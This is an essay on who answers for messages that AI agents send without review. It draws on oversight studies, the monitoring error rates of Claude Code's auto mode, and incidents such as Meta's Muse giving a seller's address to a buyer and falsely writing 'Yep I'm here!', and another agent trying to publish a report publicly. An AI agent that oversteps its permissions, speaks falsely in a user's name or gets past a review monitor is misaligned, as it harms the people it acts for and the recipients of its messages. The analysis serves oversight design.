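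With a short description of the action, participants approved 55% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's instructions and a full log lowered it to 33%. An interface that linked the attachment to its source and stated the combined effect lowered it to 24%, though this last drop could be due to chance. Participants with that interface took about 33 seconds per decision, twice as long as those with the short description, and refused 14% of harmless requests instead of 8%. Every other request was harmful, which would keep people alert, so people who see one harmful request a week would probably do worse.

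### Ways to ask less often

If reviewers' attention runs out, the obvious response is to save it for the actions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe despite having more oversight. The comparison is an illustration, not an experiment, but it is consistent with the decline among Anthropic's testers.

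One way to choose is by risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests considering whether an action can be undone. Most messages would then fall in the strict group, because an email can't be undone once the recipient has read it. That group could also get a better kind of review. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation for straightforward actions and, for others, hands control to a person who can change the details first.

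An account holder can also set standing rules, such as letting an agent email three colleagues freely and holding everything else for approval. This saves effort, but it would have let the invoice file through, because the auditor was an approved recipient. Rules also tend to become broader. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules letting the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

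In Yan's test, standing rules did worse than asking every time. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as sending or publishing. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Nearly half of those who saw the public post allowed it. Yan doesn't establish why, but people who have just written rules may assume that anything reaching them has already passed a check. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

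AP2 allows a tighter standing rule. A user who won't be present can sign a mandate that sets limits, such as a budget, and the merchant checks the purchase against them. The agent can't loosen the limits, and the mandate should expire as soon as the task allows. But these limits work better for purchases than for messages, because a merchant can't check a message for tact the way it checks a price against a budget.

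With delayed sending, unlike drafting, a message goes out even if nobody reviews it. Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it, and an agent's messages could wait an hour. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for this. The delay would help a person who is at their desk and sees a notification, but Balić was asleep, so issue 1067 would still have been posted, an hour later.

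Finally, a second model can review the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and it has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since 14 August 2026. A fast filter checks actions first, and any it flags are examined more carefully. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. In one case at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The attempt was similar to what Codex did to Balić, and auto mode blocked it.

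Measured error rates vary widely with the test. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. A later version caught 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an earlier version missed 81% in an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests.

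The ambiguous cases are probably the closest to issue 1067, where it was unclear whether "escalate" covered posting to a stranger's tracker. Anthropic's review of the early version's mistakes supports this, since in most of those examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

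Having a person review every request after the model may not help much. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Auto mode and the testers together would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

### Two harmful messages in 200

The table applies the published rates to a hypothetical week in which an agent attempts 200 outward actions, two of them harmful. The fifth row uses the error rates of the early auto mode. In the last row, a person reads the roughly 19 actions flagged by that mode's fast filter, which missed 6.6% of the real oversteps and flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions.

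| Review | Harmful actions that go out | Harmless actions refused | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | None |
| Person sees all 200, as attentive as Anthropic's testers | 1.7 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Person sees all 200 with a short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 1.1 | 17 | 54 minutes |
| Person sees all 200 with linked history (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.5 | 28 | 111 minutes |
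| Second model alone | 0.3 | 1 | None |
| Fast filter, then a person reads about 19 with linked history | 0.6 | 2 | 10 minutes |

These rates come from different tasks, so the large differences between rows are more informative than the small ones. Over a year, a person as attentive as Anthropic's testers would let through about 90 of 104 harmful actions, while one who kept up the concentration of Hossain's best group would let through about 25. But few people would keep that up, because each week they would spend nearly two hours reviewing and refuse 28 harmless actions to stop one or two harmful ones.

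Filtering first cuts the person's reading to ten minutes. To match the second model alone, the person would still have to catch 89% of the harmful actions among those 19, and Hossain's best group caught 76%. But if the model did as badly as it did on the ambiguous requests, it would let through 1.6 of the two harmful actions on average, and the person's review would be well worth the ten minutes.

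The table counts only harm. With the second model alone, about 198 messages a week would go out in the name of an account holder who had not read them. That is probably fine for confirming meetings, but not for a bug report or review that strangers will use to judge the account holder. If ten of the 200 messages were public statements like these, the account holder could read all ten in about six minutes a week, and the model could screen the rest.

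## What obligations an agent's message creates for the account holder

Even if people review their agents' messages carefully, some will go out unread, and a few of those will be messages the account holder would never have sent. Of these, the law mostly deals with messages that order goods or move money. Recipients of the others may still expect something, such as an explanation, an apology or whatever the message said would happen.

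### "Yep I'm here!"

Matt Robb, a Toronto YouTuber who reviews consumer technology, had a keyboard to sell. In late September 2026 he let Muse, a personal agent Meta had launched that month, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him as saying he went into it "like a guinea pig".

Muse accepted a low offer from a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without Robb's knowledge. Muse described what happened next in a message to Robb, who posted a screenshot, and Constantin (2026) gives the times in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and messaged several times, but nobody came down. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account told him "Yep I'm here!", though Robb wasn't there. The buyer left at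 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. By the time Robb heard about this late that night, Muse had also apologized to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try again another day.

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, according to Arntz's *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (2026), which cites Business Insider. But Robb says Muse never asked whether it could share the address or arrange a visit. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta designed Muse to ask before sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized. A reply that invites a stranger to someone's home could count as either.

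David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, said that when the company had investigated similar reports, the agent had followed direct instructions and had asked for permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer had turned up. While Meta was still investigating, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had.

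Robb told Muse never to do that again, and never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. He said it replied, "You're right, and I'm sorry." He and the buyer later made amends, and Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong.

Robb didn't blame the buyer. *Man Says Meta's Muse AI Gave His Home Address Out to Strangers* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his post: "He did exactly what 'I' told him to do." Robb put "I" in quotation marks because he hadn't told the buyer anything, but the buyer had no reason to think the message came from anyone else.

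### What a sender can owe

A message can leave its sender with several duties, which don't always arise together. If it makes a claim, the sender may have to give reasons for it when challenged, or withdraw it. If it makes a promise, the sender may have to keep it. The sender may owe a reply to people who write back. A sender who has misled someone may have to correct the mistake or apologize for it. An apology goes further than a correction because it accepts some fault. The sender may also have to compensate people for time or money they spent because of the message.

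Robb's buyer could have asked for all of these. An agent using Robb's account had agreed to sell the buyer a keyboard, falsely told him that Robb was there, and apologized. The buyer had also written several times without getting a useful answer, and had wasted an evening. If Robb had sent the messages himself, he would plainly have owed the buyer a good deal. It is less clear how much of that he owed for messages he didn't know about.

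### Did Robb promise to sell the keyboard?

The buyer thought they had a deal. Whether Robb had promised anything depends on what a promise is, and the main philosophical accounts agree about most ordinary promises but disagree about this case.

In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle sets out conditions for making a promise. The speaker has to say that they will do something, the hearer has to prefer that they do it, and it mustn't be obvious that they would have done it anyway. The speaker also has to intend the words to put them under an obligation, which Searle calls the essential condition. A liar can still make a promise, because Searle doesn't require an insincere speaker to intend to keep it, but the liar does intend to be taken at their word. Robb had no intentions about this buyer, so by Searle's conditions he made no promise.

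Robb might have intended in advance to be bound by Muse's deal. If he had told Muse to accept any offer above $60, it seems he would have meant to be bound by any deal within that limit, like someone who asks a friend to run their flea market stall. But his complaint about the "lowball price" suggests that he hadn't thought of himself as agreeing to any price Muse could get.

Robert Brandom's account in *Making It Explicit* (1994) is much better for the buyer. Brandom compares conversation to a game in which each participant keeps score of the others' commitments. A commitment is a public status that people acquire by doing something that entitles others to treat them as committed, whatever they intended. His example is the "queen's shilling" of eighteenth-century England. Accepting this coin from a recruiting officer counted as joining the army, and recruiters could offer it in taverns to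 men too drunk to know what they were taking.

By that standard, the buyer was entitled to treat Robb as having agreed, since the acceptance and the address both came from the account with the listing. But the drunk recruit took the coin himself, while the closest Robb came to accepting was switching on automatic replies. It is debatable whether that entitles strangers to hold him to everything the replies say. The case for it is probably stronger on Marketplace, where a listing invites strangers to make deals through the account, than on a site where people only talk.

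In Brandom's account, each participant also keeps their own score. These scores can differ, and none is official. The buyer could reasonably have counted Robb as committed at 9:15, even though Robb would have denied it if asked. This account describes the misunderstanding well, but it doesn't settle who should bear its cost.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts from the hearer's interest in knowing what other people will do. Under his main principle, people must do what they have led someone to expect if four conditions hold: they created the expectation voluntarily and intentionally, they knew the other person wanted assurance, they aimed to provide it, and both sides understood all this. The hearer can release them, and a special justification can excuse them. Robb does not meet the first condition, so Scanlon's principle leads to the same conclusion as Searle's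 conditions.

Scanlon has other principles for people who haven't promised. One requires due care not to give others reasonable but false expectations when they stand to lose something significant by relying on those expectations. Another requires anyone who has created such an expectation, intentionally or through negligence, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A warning is often enough. If Robb was careless and had learned at nine o'clock that a buyer was on his way, he would have had to tell the buyer not to come, but he wouldn't have had to sell him the keyboard.

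This seems to fit agents' messages best because it ties what the account holder owes to what the recipient stands to lose and what the account holder could have foreseen. It also makes Robb's carelessness matter, and his carelessness is hard to judge. Meta promotes Muse for answering Marketplace messages and says the agent checks before sensitive actions, so an ordinary user could reasonably have expected it to ask first. But Robb reviews technology for a living and treated the day as an experiment. Arntz warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to commit its user to a meeting. Someone who has read that warning and still switches on automatic replies has less of an excuse than Robb did.

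### Speaking through somebody else

Philosophers have tried to explain how one person's words can commit another. Kirk Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* (2020) argues that a spokesperson holds a role, somewhat as a referee does, and that words spoken in that role commit the person or group represented much as if that person or group had spoken. His earlier paper, *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), explains the role by rules that people have accepted, under which the spokesperson's announcement counts as the group's.

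Robb gave Muse a role when he asked it to deal with buyers, but Balić never gave Codex the role of speaking for him to Wokwi, unless "escalate" is read to include it. Ludwig's account therefore makes it easier to attribute Muse's deal to Robb than the bug report to Balić, although the two men were equally unaware of what their agents were sending.

But audiences normally know when they are listening to a spokesperson. A press officer says the company regrets the delay, whereas Muse wrote "I'm here" and let the buyer assume Robb had typed it. That is more like ghostwriting, and a ghostwritten speech becomes the politician's own only when the politician adopts it. A human assistant who told the buyer "Yep I'm here!" in Robb's name, knowing Robb was out, would have been lying, and it would be odd to call that speaking for Robb.

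In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), written before today's language models, the philosopher Philip Nickel discusses programs that compose original messages for new situations. He argues that such a program can author a message while law or convention assigns responsibility for it to somebody else, as with other speech by proxy.

Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI Assertion* (2025), doubt that current language models can assert anything in their own right. They argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it for getting things wrong. They think even models trained to be accurate fail the second condition, though people can use them to make assertions by proxy. The buyer's negative rating, for example, went to Robb and had no effect on Muse. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, either Robb asserted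 "Yep I'm here!" by proxy or nobody asserted it.

The second answer seems more accurate for that message, but it doesn't free Robb of responsibility. When a broken station clock shows the wrong time, nobody is asserting anything, yet the railway still has to fix it and may owe something to passengers who missed their trains.

### What Robb and Balić owed

The table applies the five duties to the deal Muse made, issue 1067 in Wokwi's tracker, and the apology Muse sent without Robb's knowledge.

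| Duty | Muse's deal and "Yep I'm here!" | The bug report | Muse's apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for the claim | Withdraw it as false | Confirm the fault or withdraw the report | Explain who wrote it |
| Perform the promise | Probably not, but give prompt notice | None made | Only if Robb adopts the offer of another day |
| Reply | Yes, once he knew | Yes, when the maintainer asked | Yes, if the buyer answers it |
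| Correct or apologize | Both | Correct; an apology is a courtesy | Correct it, then apologize in person |
| Make good the time | A modest gesture | Save the maintainer further work | Very little |

Brandom thinks that people who assert something take on responsibility for justifying it and allow others to repeat it on their authority. Balić hadn't asserted that his firmware stalled in Wokwi's emulator, but he was best placed to check, since he had the firmware and the logs. Shaked might also have spent days looking for a fault because the report carried Balić's name. This gave Balić a reason to answer for the report even though he hadn't written it. That reason would be much weaker if an agent had posted a claim about something its owner knew no more about than anyone else, such as the history of the ESP32. In that case, the owner would only need to withdraw the claim.

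An agent's message can create a duty to reply, which the account holder may easily overlook. Nobody has to answer every stranger who writes to them, but a bug report is a request for a response, and a maintainer who responds has reason to expect that someone will answer. When Shaked asked whether Balić had figured the problem out, he wouldn't have known without a reply. An agent could have answered for Balić, but that would probably have drawn Shaked further into a conversation Balić wasn't taking part in. Robb couldn't have answered a buyer he didn't know about, so his duty to reply began when he read Muse's message late that night.

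Muse's apology is the oddest of the three. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) groups apologies with thanks and congratulations, as acts that express the speaker's state of mind about something that has happened. But when the buyer received the apology, Robb didn't know there was anything to regret. If the buyer had accepted it, he would have forgiven Robb because of regret that Robb didn't feel. On finding out, he might well have been angrier than if he had received no apology. So Robb had to correct Muse's apology too, and he still had to make his own.

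He also had to be careful what he apologized for. He hadn't deliberately stood anybody up, and saying so would have been another false claim. What he could honestly regret was handing over his conversations without checking on them. (In Ontario, where Robb is based, the Apology Act of 2009 prevents an apology from counting as an admission of fault in civil cases, so Muse's version probably did him little legal harm.)

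The offer to try again another day made things worse because it was a second commitment that Robb hadn't approved. He had to either honor it or cancel with the buyer before they made another trip.

The buyer spent at least 23 minutes outside the building, plus travel time both ways. Making Robb pay him by the hour would be excessive, but it would have been decent of Robb to deliver the keyboard at the agreed price. Robb might then have had a fair complaint against Meta for the difference.

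### When disowning a message works

An account holder can disown a message by telling the recipient that an agent wrote it and that they don't stand by it. This works best before the recipient has acted on the message. If Robb had written to the buyer before the buyer set out, there would have been almost nothing to put right, but by 9:38 Robb could only explain. Balić's case falls between these two, since Shaked had read the report and asked about it but seems to have done little more.

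Account holders who reject an agent's message also have to give up anything they gained from it. Robb couldn't have rejected the price as Muse's mistake and still kept a deposit from the buyer.

The excuse also gets weaker with use. An account holder may not have expected the agent to make a deal the first time, but after that they know it can, and if they leave the same setting on, they fail to take the care that Scanlon's principle requires. Robb was therefore right to tell the agent to check with him before agreeing to a pickup, but turning automatic replies off would have been safer, since an agent can misread an instruction.

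Disowning a message is easy for the account holder but can harm the recipient, who usually can't check whether an agent really wrote it. A recipient who believes the explanation has still lost time, and may have turned down another keyboard because this purchase seemed settled. They also have to wonder about the account's other messages, because if Muse wrote "Yep I'm here!", it may also have written that the keyboard was in good condition.

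An account holder who disavows an agent's message would cause the recipient less trouble by listing every message the agent sent, saying which ones they stand by, and offering something to make up for the inconvenience. The offer also makes the disavowal easier to believe, because someone who had simply changed their mind would be less likely to make one.

### An email to the FBI and a dating profile

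Some recipients can't simply disregard a message once the sender withdraws it. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported on 20 September one user's allegation that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. If something like this happened, the user would have trouble disowning the email, because an investigator can't assume that a withdrawn report was false. People also withdraw true reports when they are frightened. If an agent's email accused somebody of a crime, the account holder would owe a correction to the accused as well as to the FBI.

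The other case concerns feelings more than facts. In February 2026, Agence France-Presse reported on Jack Luo, a computer-science student in California. He had set up an agent with OpenClaw, the program MJ Rathbun's operator also used, and told it to explore what it could do. He says he later found that it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents look for matches for their owners, and was screening candidates. He says he hadn't directed it to do this and that the profile didn't show who he really was. As with Robb's automatic replies, how far the agent exceeded its instructions depends on how broadly one reads them.

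The dating profile made claims about Luo, and only he could say which were false. It did not commit him to dating anyone. People on dating sites often stop replying without explanation, and most users expect that, but silence seems worse when someone has been confiding in a program and thinks they have been talking to a man who lost interest. Anyone who had confided in the program would deserve to know what had happened, but deleting the profile would be enough for someone who had only seen it.

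### How people divide the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on how ordinary people divide responsibility between an AI and its user. They recruited participants in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each participant read a short story in which an AI (or, in one experiment, a person) hacked bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far they had caused the losses and how much blame they deserved, among other things.

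In the first experiment, 50 participants read that a user had told an AI to make money and that the AI had chosen to do it by hacking. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45 (*d*z = 0.66). The gap was slightly bigger for causing the losses, with the AI at 80 and the user at 42 (*d*z = 0.78). The effect size *d*z is the average gap between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that gap across participants. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

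The second experiment varied how much the user had decided. Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people and assigned them to three versions of the story. (The group sizes they give, 54, 56 and 52, add up to 162, so there is a small error somewhere.)

| What the user decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Effect size (*d*z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
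| To make money; the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| Neither; the AI chose the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

The user's blame fell sharply when the AI chose the method, but hardly changed further when the AI also chose the goal. Robb's case is closest to the middle row, since he wanted to sell a keyboard and Muse decided how. If people judge messages as they judge bank robberies, they would blame Muse more than Robb but still blame Robb a fair amount. They would also blame an account holder less for giving vague instructions than for specifying the bad method, which is a problem for anyone who wants account holders to give their agents precise instructions.

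A third experiment, with 160 recruits, swapped the roles so an AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out. When the person chose to hack, participants rated the person's blame at 94 and the AI's at 25 (*d*z = 1.80). In the second experiment, they had rated the AI's blame at only 74 for the same choice. So people seem to blame an AI less than a human for the same act, but not so much less that the blame shifts back to the user.

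The last two experiments, also with 160 participants each, added other parties. In one version of the fourth, the developer had skipped safety tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants saw the developer as a major cause and gave the user significantly lower ratings than in the second experiment, although leaving the AI unsupervised might have been expected to raise them. The AI's ratings barely changed. In the fifth, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, the user's blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI.

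These comparisons are between people recruited for separate experiments, whose average age was 45 in the fifth and 38 in the second, so some of the difference may come from the samples. But a drop from 50 to 28 is large when the main change was a more detailed description of the same AI. An account holder who explains that Meta's language model sent a message through an automatic-reply feature may therefore be judged less harshly than one who says "my assistant sent it".

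Carro and Lagnado asked about blame for a serious crime, not about what the user should do afterwards. People often owe something for harm that was barely their fault, as when a dog's lead snaps, the dog spills a stranger's coffee and the owner offers to replace it. The participants in the study also knew from the start what the AI had done, whereas Robb's buyer didn't and gave Robb the negative rating.

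## Does telling recipients that an agent wrote it change their judgement?

Carro and Lagnado found that people who know an AI was involved put much of the blame on it. If labelling "Yep I'm here!" as written by an agent would have had the same effect on Robb's buyer, account holders have a good reason to want their agents labelled, because recipients would blame the account holder less for an agent's mistakes.

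A label might also make recipients discount the messages that go well. Someone who sends thanks, an apology or an assurance wants the recipient to take it as their own, and a label could make it nearly worthless. This problem is most serious for the view that agents should act under their own names, which makes labels unavoidable. It matters less if the lender of a credential answers for everything, since Robb would owe the buyer much the same with or without a label. People who want a person to approve every message might say that approved words need no label, but recipients may disagree.

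### An apology from John

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested a label disclosing AI help on 399 people in two studies. In the first, 119 participants imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John, then having the plan harshly criticized at a community meeting. Some participants read a text message in which John apologized for his own suggestions, and others read one in which he blamed the participant's suggestions. Half of the messages included the line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". ChatGPT had written all of the messages, and the labelled and unlabelled versions were otherwise identical.

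Khadpe and colleagues wanted to measure each message's diagnosticity, which is how much it helps a reader decide what kind of person sent it. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write as John did (*w*), and then how likely a cold person would be (*c*). The score is

*w* / (*w* + *c*)

If a participant answered 6 for the warm person and 2 for the cold one, the message would score 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, which points towards warmth. Equal ratings give 0.5, which means the message doesn't help the reader tell warm from cold. A score below 0.5 points towards coldness.

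The apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The blaming message rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but with about 30 people in each group, that smaller change could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

The second study, with 280 participants, added a message of thanks and a boast, both sent after a successful fair. This time participants rated John's warmth directly, from 1 to 7.

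| John's message | No label | AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

Both falls were statistically significant and neither rise was. So there is good evidence that the label makes recipients think less of the sender of a kind message, but only weak evidence that it softens an unkind one.

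### Weaker evidence or bad evidence?

If we treat the ratings as rough probabilities, a reader who starts out thinking John is equally likely to be warm or cold would put the chance that he is warm at 75% after the unlabelled apology and 50% after the labelled one. The label didn't push the chance below 50% or make the blaming message look worse, so participants don't seem to have taken AI use as a sign that John was cold or a bad friend. They seem to have ignored much of what the labelled messages implied about him.

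Their explanations for why John had used AI fit this. They mostly suggested that he needed help finding the words, and only nine of the 145 reasons the researchers coded concerned bad character. But the label lowered John's competence ratings from 4.70 to 4.09 across all four messages. That is awkward for someone like Balić, who worried about what strangers would think of his technical ability. If issue 1067 had carried a label, they would have known that he didn't write it, but they might also have wondered why he needed help.

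Recipients are right to ignore a message as evidence of the account holder's feelings if the account holder never saw it. Muse's apology to the buyer was no evidence of whether Robb was sorry, so a score of 0.50 would have been about right. Discounting an apology is much less fair to someone who spent an hour on it and asked a chatbot to fix the grammar. The disclosure "Written with the help of AI" covers both cases, and a recipient can't tell which one applies.

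### When labels matter less

The idea that a label dampens a message helps explain two older findings that Khadpe and colleagues discuss. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues found that people trusted Airbnb hosts less when they knew the hosts had used AI to write their profiles. In 2020, Hohenstein and Jung found that people held a sender less responsible for a conversation that went badly if they knew AI had helped with the messages. Hohenstein and Jung called the AI a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

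Not every study finds a penalty. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a larger experiment from 2024 in which an AI label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found a text. Those ratings were of the text, though, and people can accept an argument while thinking less of whoever sent it.

Disclosure doesn't always bring a penalty when money is at stake, either. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) had 1,637 people play a game in which one player writes a message to persuade another to send them points worth real money. Some writers had AI predictive text. Telling the other player this made little or no difference to how many points they sent, and writers with AI earned the same trust in less time. Similarly, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted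 Responses to Electronic Messages* found that 78% of participants were satisfied with a reply to a patient's message when told a computer had written it, compared with 81% when told nothing.

These results are easier to reconcile if the penalty depends on what the recipient wants from the message. A patient mainly wants correct information, and a player in a one-off game wants to know whether they will get their money back. Somebody reading an apology wants to know whether the sender is sorry, and the effort put into it is part of the evidence. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes an experiment by Zhu and Molnar that supports this. It reports that participants thought senders of AI-generated messages had made less mental effort and that the text reflected the senders' feelings less accurately, and that these two beliefs fully explained the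 penalty.

A bug report is closer to the patient's message. Shaked needed the logs and the steps to reproduce the fault, which were useful whoever had typed them. Labelling the report as written by an agent would probably have done little harm to Balić's standing with him.

### Messages the sender never read

Almost all of this research concerns assisted writing, in which a person asks for a text, can edit it and decides whether to send it. There seems to be no published experiment on how recipients judge someone whose agent sent a message the person hadn't reviewed.

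In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a friend's thanks or a job application. People told that Alex had generated the whole message with a chatbot and changed nothing had far worse impressions of Alex than people who believed Alex had written the same words (*d* = 1.69, about twice the conventional threshold for a large effect). The study didn't test messages that an agent sends without the person's knowledge, because Alex had still chosen to send the email. Recipients might judge a sender who didn't know a message existed more harshly, or they might excuse the sender and blame the agent.

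Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, come closer to the case of an agent acting without review, but they studied decisions rather than messages. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played games for real money, and ChatGPT sometimes made the choices for a player, who still received the winnings. When people knew the other player would decide, 74% trusted that player with money, compared with 62% when they knew ChatGPT would decide instead. In a game where both players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%. Letting players tune ChatGPT to their own preferences didn't help.

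Participants cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, even though they knew a real person would lose out. An agent's owner could therefore lose money as well as goodwill by labelling it honestly. However, many participants had to decide for both the human and the AI case, which may have exaggerated the difference.

In *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026), an AI stand-in voiced participants' opinions in a group discussion. One participant watched the others gradually stop treating it as a person and felt uncomfortable, because the opinion they were dismissing was the participant's own. *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025), a study of stand-ins at meetings, reports that one attendee didn't fully trust what the stand-in said. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) includes an agent that writes and sends messages automatically, but it measures which private facts people would let the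 agent share, not what recipients think of the messages. Two participants' accounts are too few to show how recipients react, though the first suggests that people can take it personally when others ignore their AI.

### Where to put the label

A label can be visible to everyone, or only to people who know where to look.

| Place | Who sees it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| In the message | Every reader, including those who get a forwarded copy | The agent, the account holder or anyone who copies the text |
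| On the profile or account | People who look at the account on the original site | The platform, if it is a badge; the account holder, if it is profile text |
| In structured data | Software, and people whose software displays it | Any service that passes the message on |
| Nowhere | Nobody | There is nothing to remove |

A label in the message is the disclosure recipients are least likely to miss. It also applies the full penalty in recipients' judgement to every message, whether or not the recipient cares that an agent wrote it.

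A notice in the profile works well if only the agent uses the account. On a shared account, a line such as "an agent writes some of my messages" makes readers unsure about all of them. Zhu and Molnar also tested this situation by telling some participants that Alex's email might or might not be AI-generated. Those participants formed clearly worse impressions than people who knew Alex had written it. With such a line in his profile, Robb would therefore have made a slightly worse impression with every message he typed himself.

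Owners may even lose less trust by giving an agent a separate account than by labelling their own messages as AI-assisted. Glessmer (2025), an academic who writes about teaching, quotes research by Schilke and Reimann that people who disclose AI use are trusted "even less than an autonomous AI agent performing the same task". Schilke and Reimann attribute this to disclosure making the person's role ambiguous. If that is right, "Maria's agent" is a clearer sender than "Maria, with AI". However, the research compares trust in a person with trust in an agent, and doesn't show what people would think of Maria when her agent writes to them.

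A machine-readable label would let recipients decide how to handle messages written by agents. Email has had a field called `Auto-Submitted` since 2004, mainly to stop two automatic repliers from answering each other forever. If agents used a similar field, a software maintainer could send their bug reports to a separate queue, while a shop could treat their messages like any others. But a recipient whose software ignores the field would think the account holder had written the message.

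### Why honest senders lose

When a message has no label, recipients mostly assume that a person wrote it. Zhu and Molnar did not tell some participants how Alex had written the email, and those participants liked Alex as much as people who knew the text was human. Yet in the previous two weeks, 46% of the whole sample had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone. Molnar writes in The Conversation that, in two experiments with more than 1,300 people, frequent users of AI were no more suspicious by default than others.

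A sender who doesn't disclose AI's help may benefit. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which was which rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative on a 100-point scale and their writers almost 8 points more confident. They also thought these writers held more extreme opinions, an impression most writers said they didn't want to give. But the writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time, and warning them about such distortions didn't make them edit more.

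So a sender who discloses AI use loses the benefit and is also trusted less. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments for *The Transparency Dilemma* and found that participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Softer wording didn't prevent this. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a human had reviewed the output, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. This suggests that an approval gate won't restore full credit to a labelled message.

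Schilke also says that trust falls furthest when somebody else exposes the sender. But this deters people only if exposure is likely. Suppose disclosing costs a sender an amount *D* in trust, being exposed costs *E*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. Keeping quiet costs less on average whenever

*q* < *D*/*E*

If being found out hurts a sender twice as much as disclosing the agent's role, the sender is better off staying silent unless the chance of getting caught is at least 50%. Detectors that are wrong about most of the commits they flag don't come close to making the risk that high.

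Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that participants viewed disclosed AI use more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly. Real recipients hardly ever make that comparison. They see a labelled message from one person and an unlabelled one from another, and usually think better of the second.

People who write their own messages can't easily prove it, since anyone can add "I wrote this myself". If it becomes widely known that people secretly use AI, readers may start to doubt everyone, including those who never use it. It therefore makes sense for the agent's developer to build in the disclosure rather than leave the choice to the sender.

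### What the law requires

The European Union now does roughly that. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems that summer, but Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* explains that they made only one change to the timing of Article 50. Generative systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026, a deadline that has also passed, to add machine-readable marks to their output.

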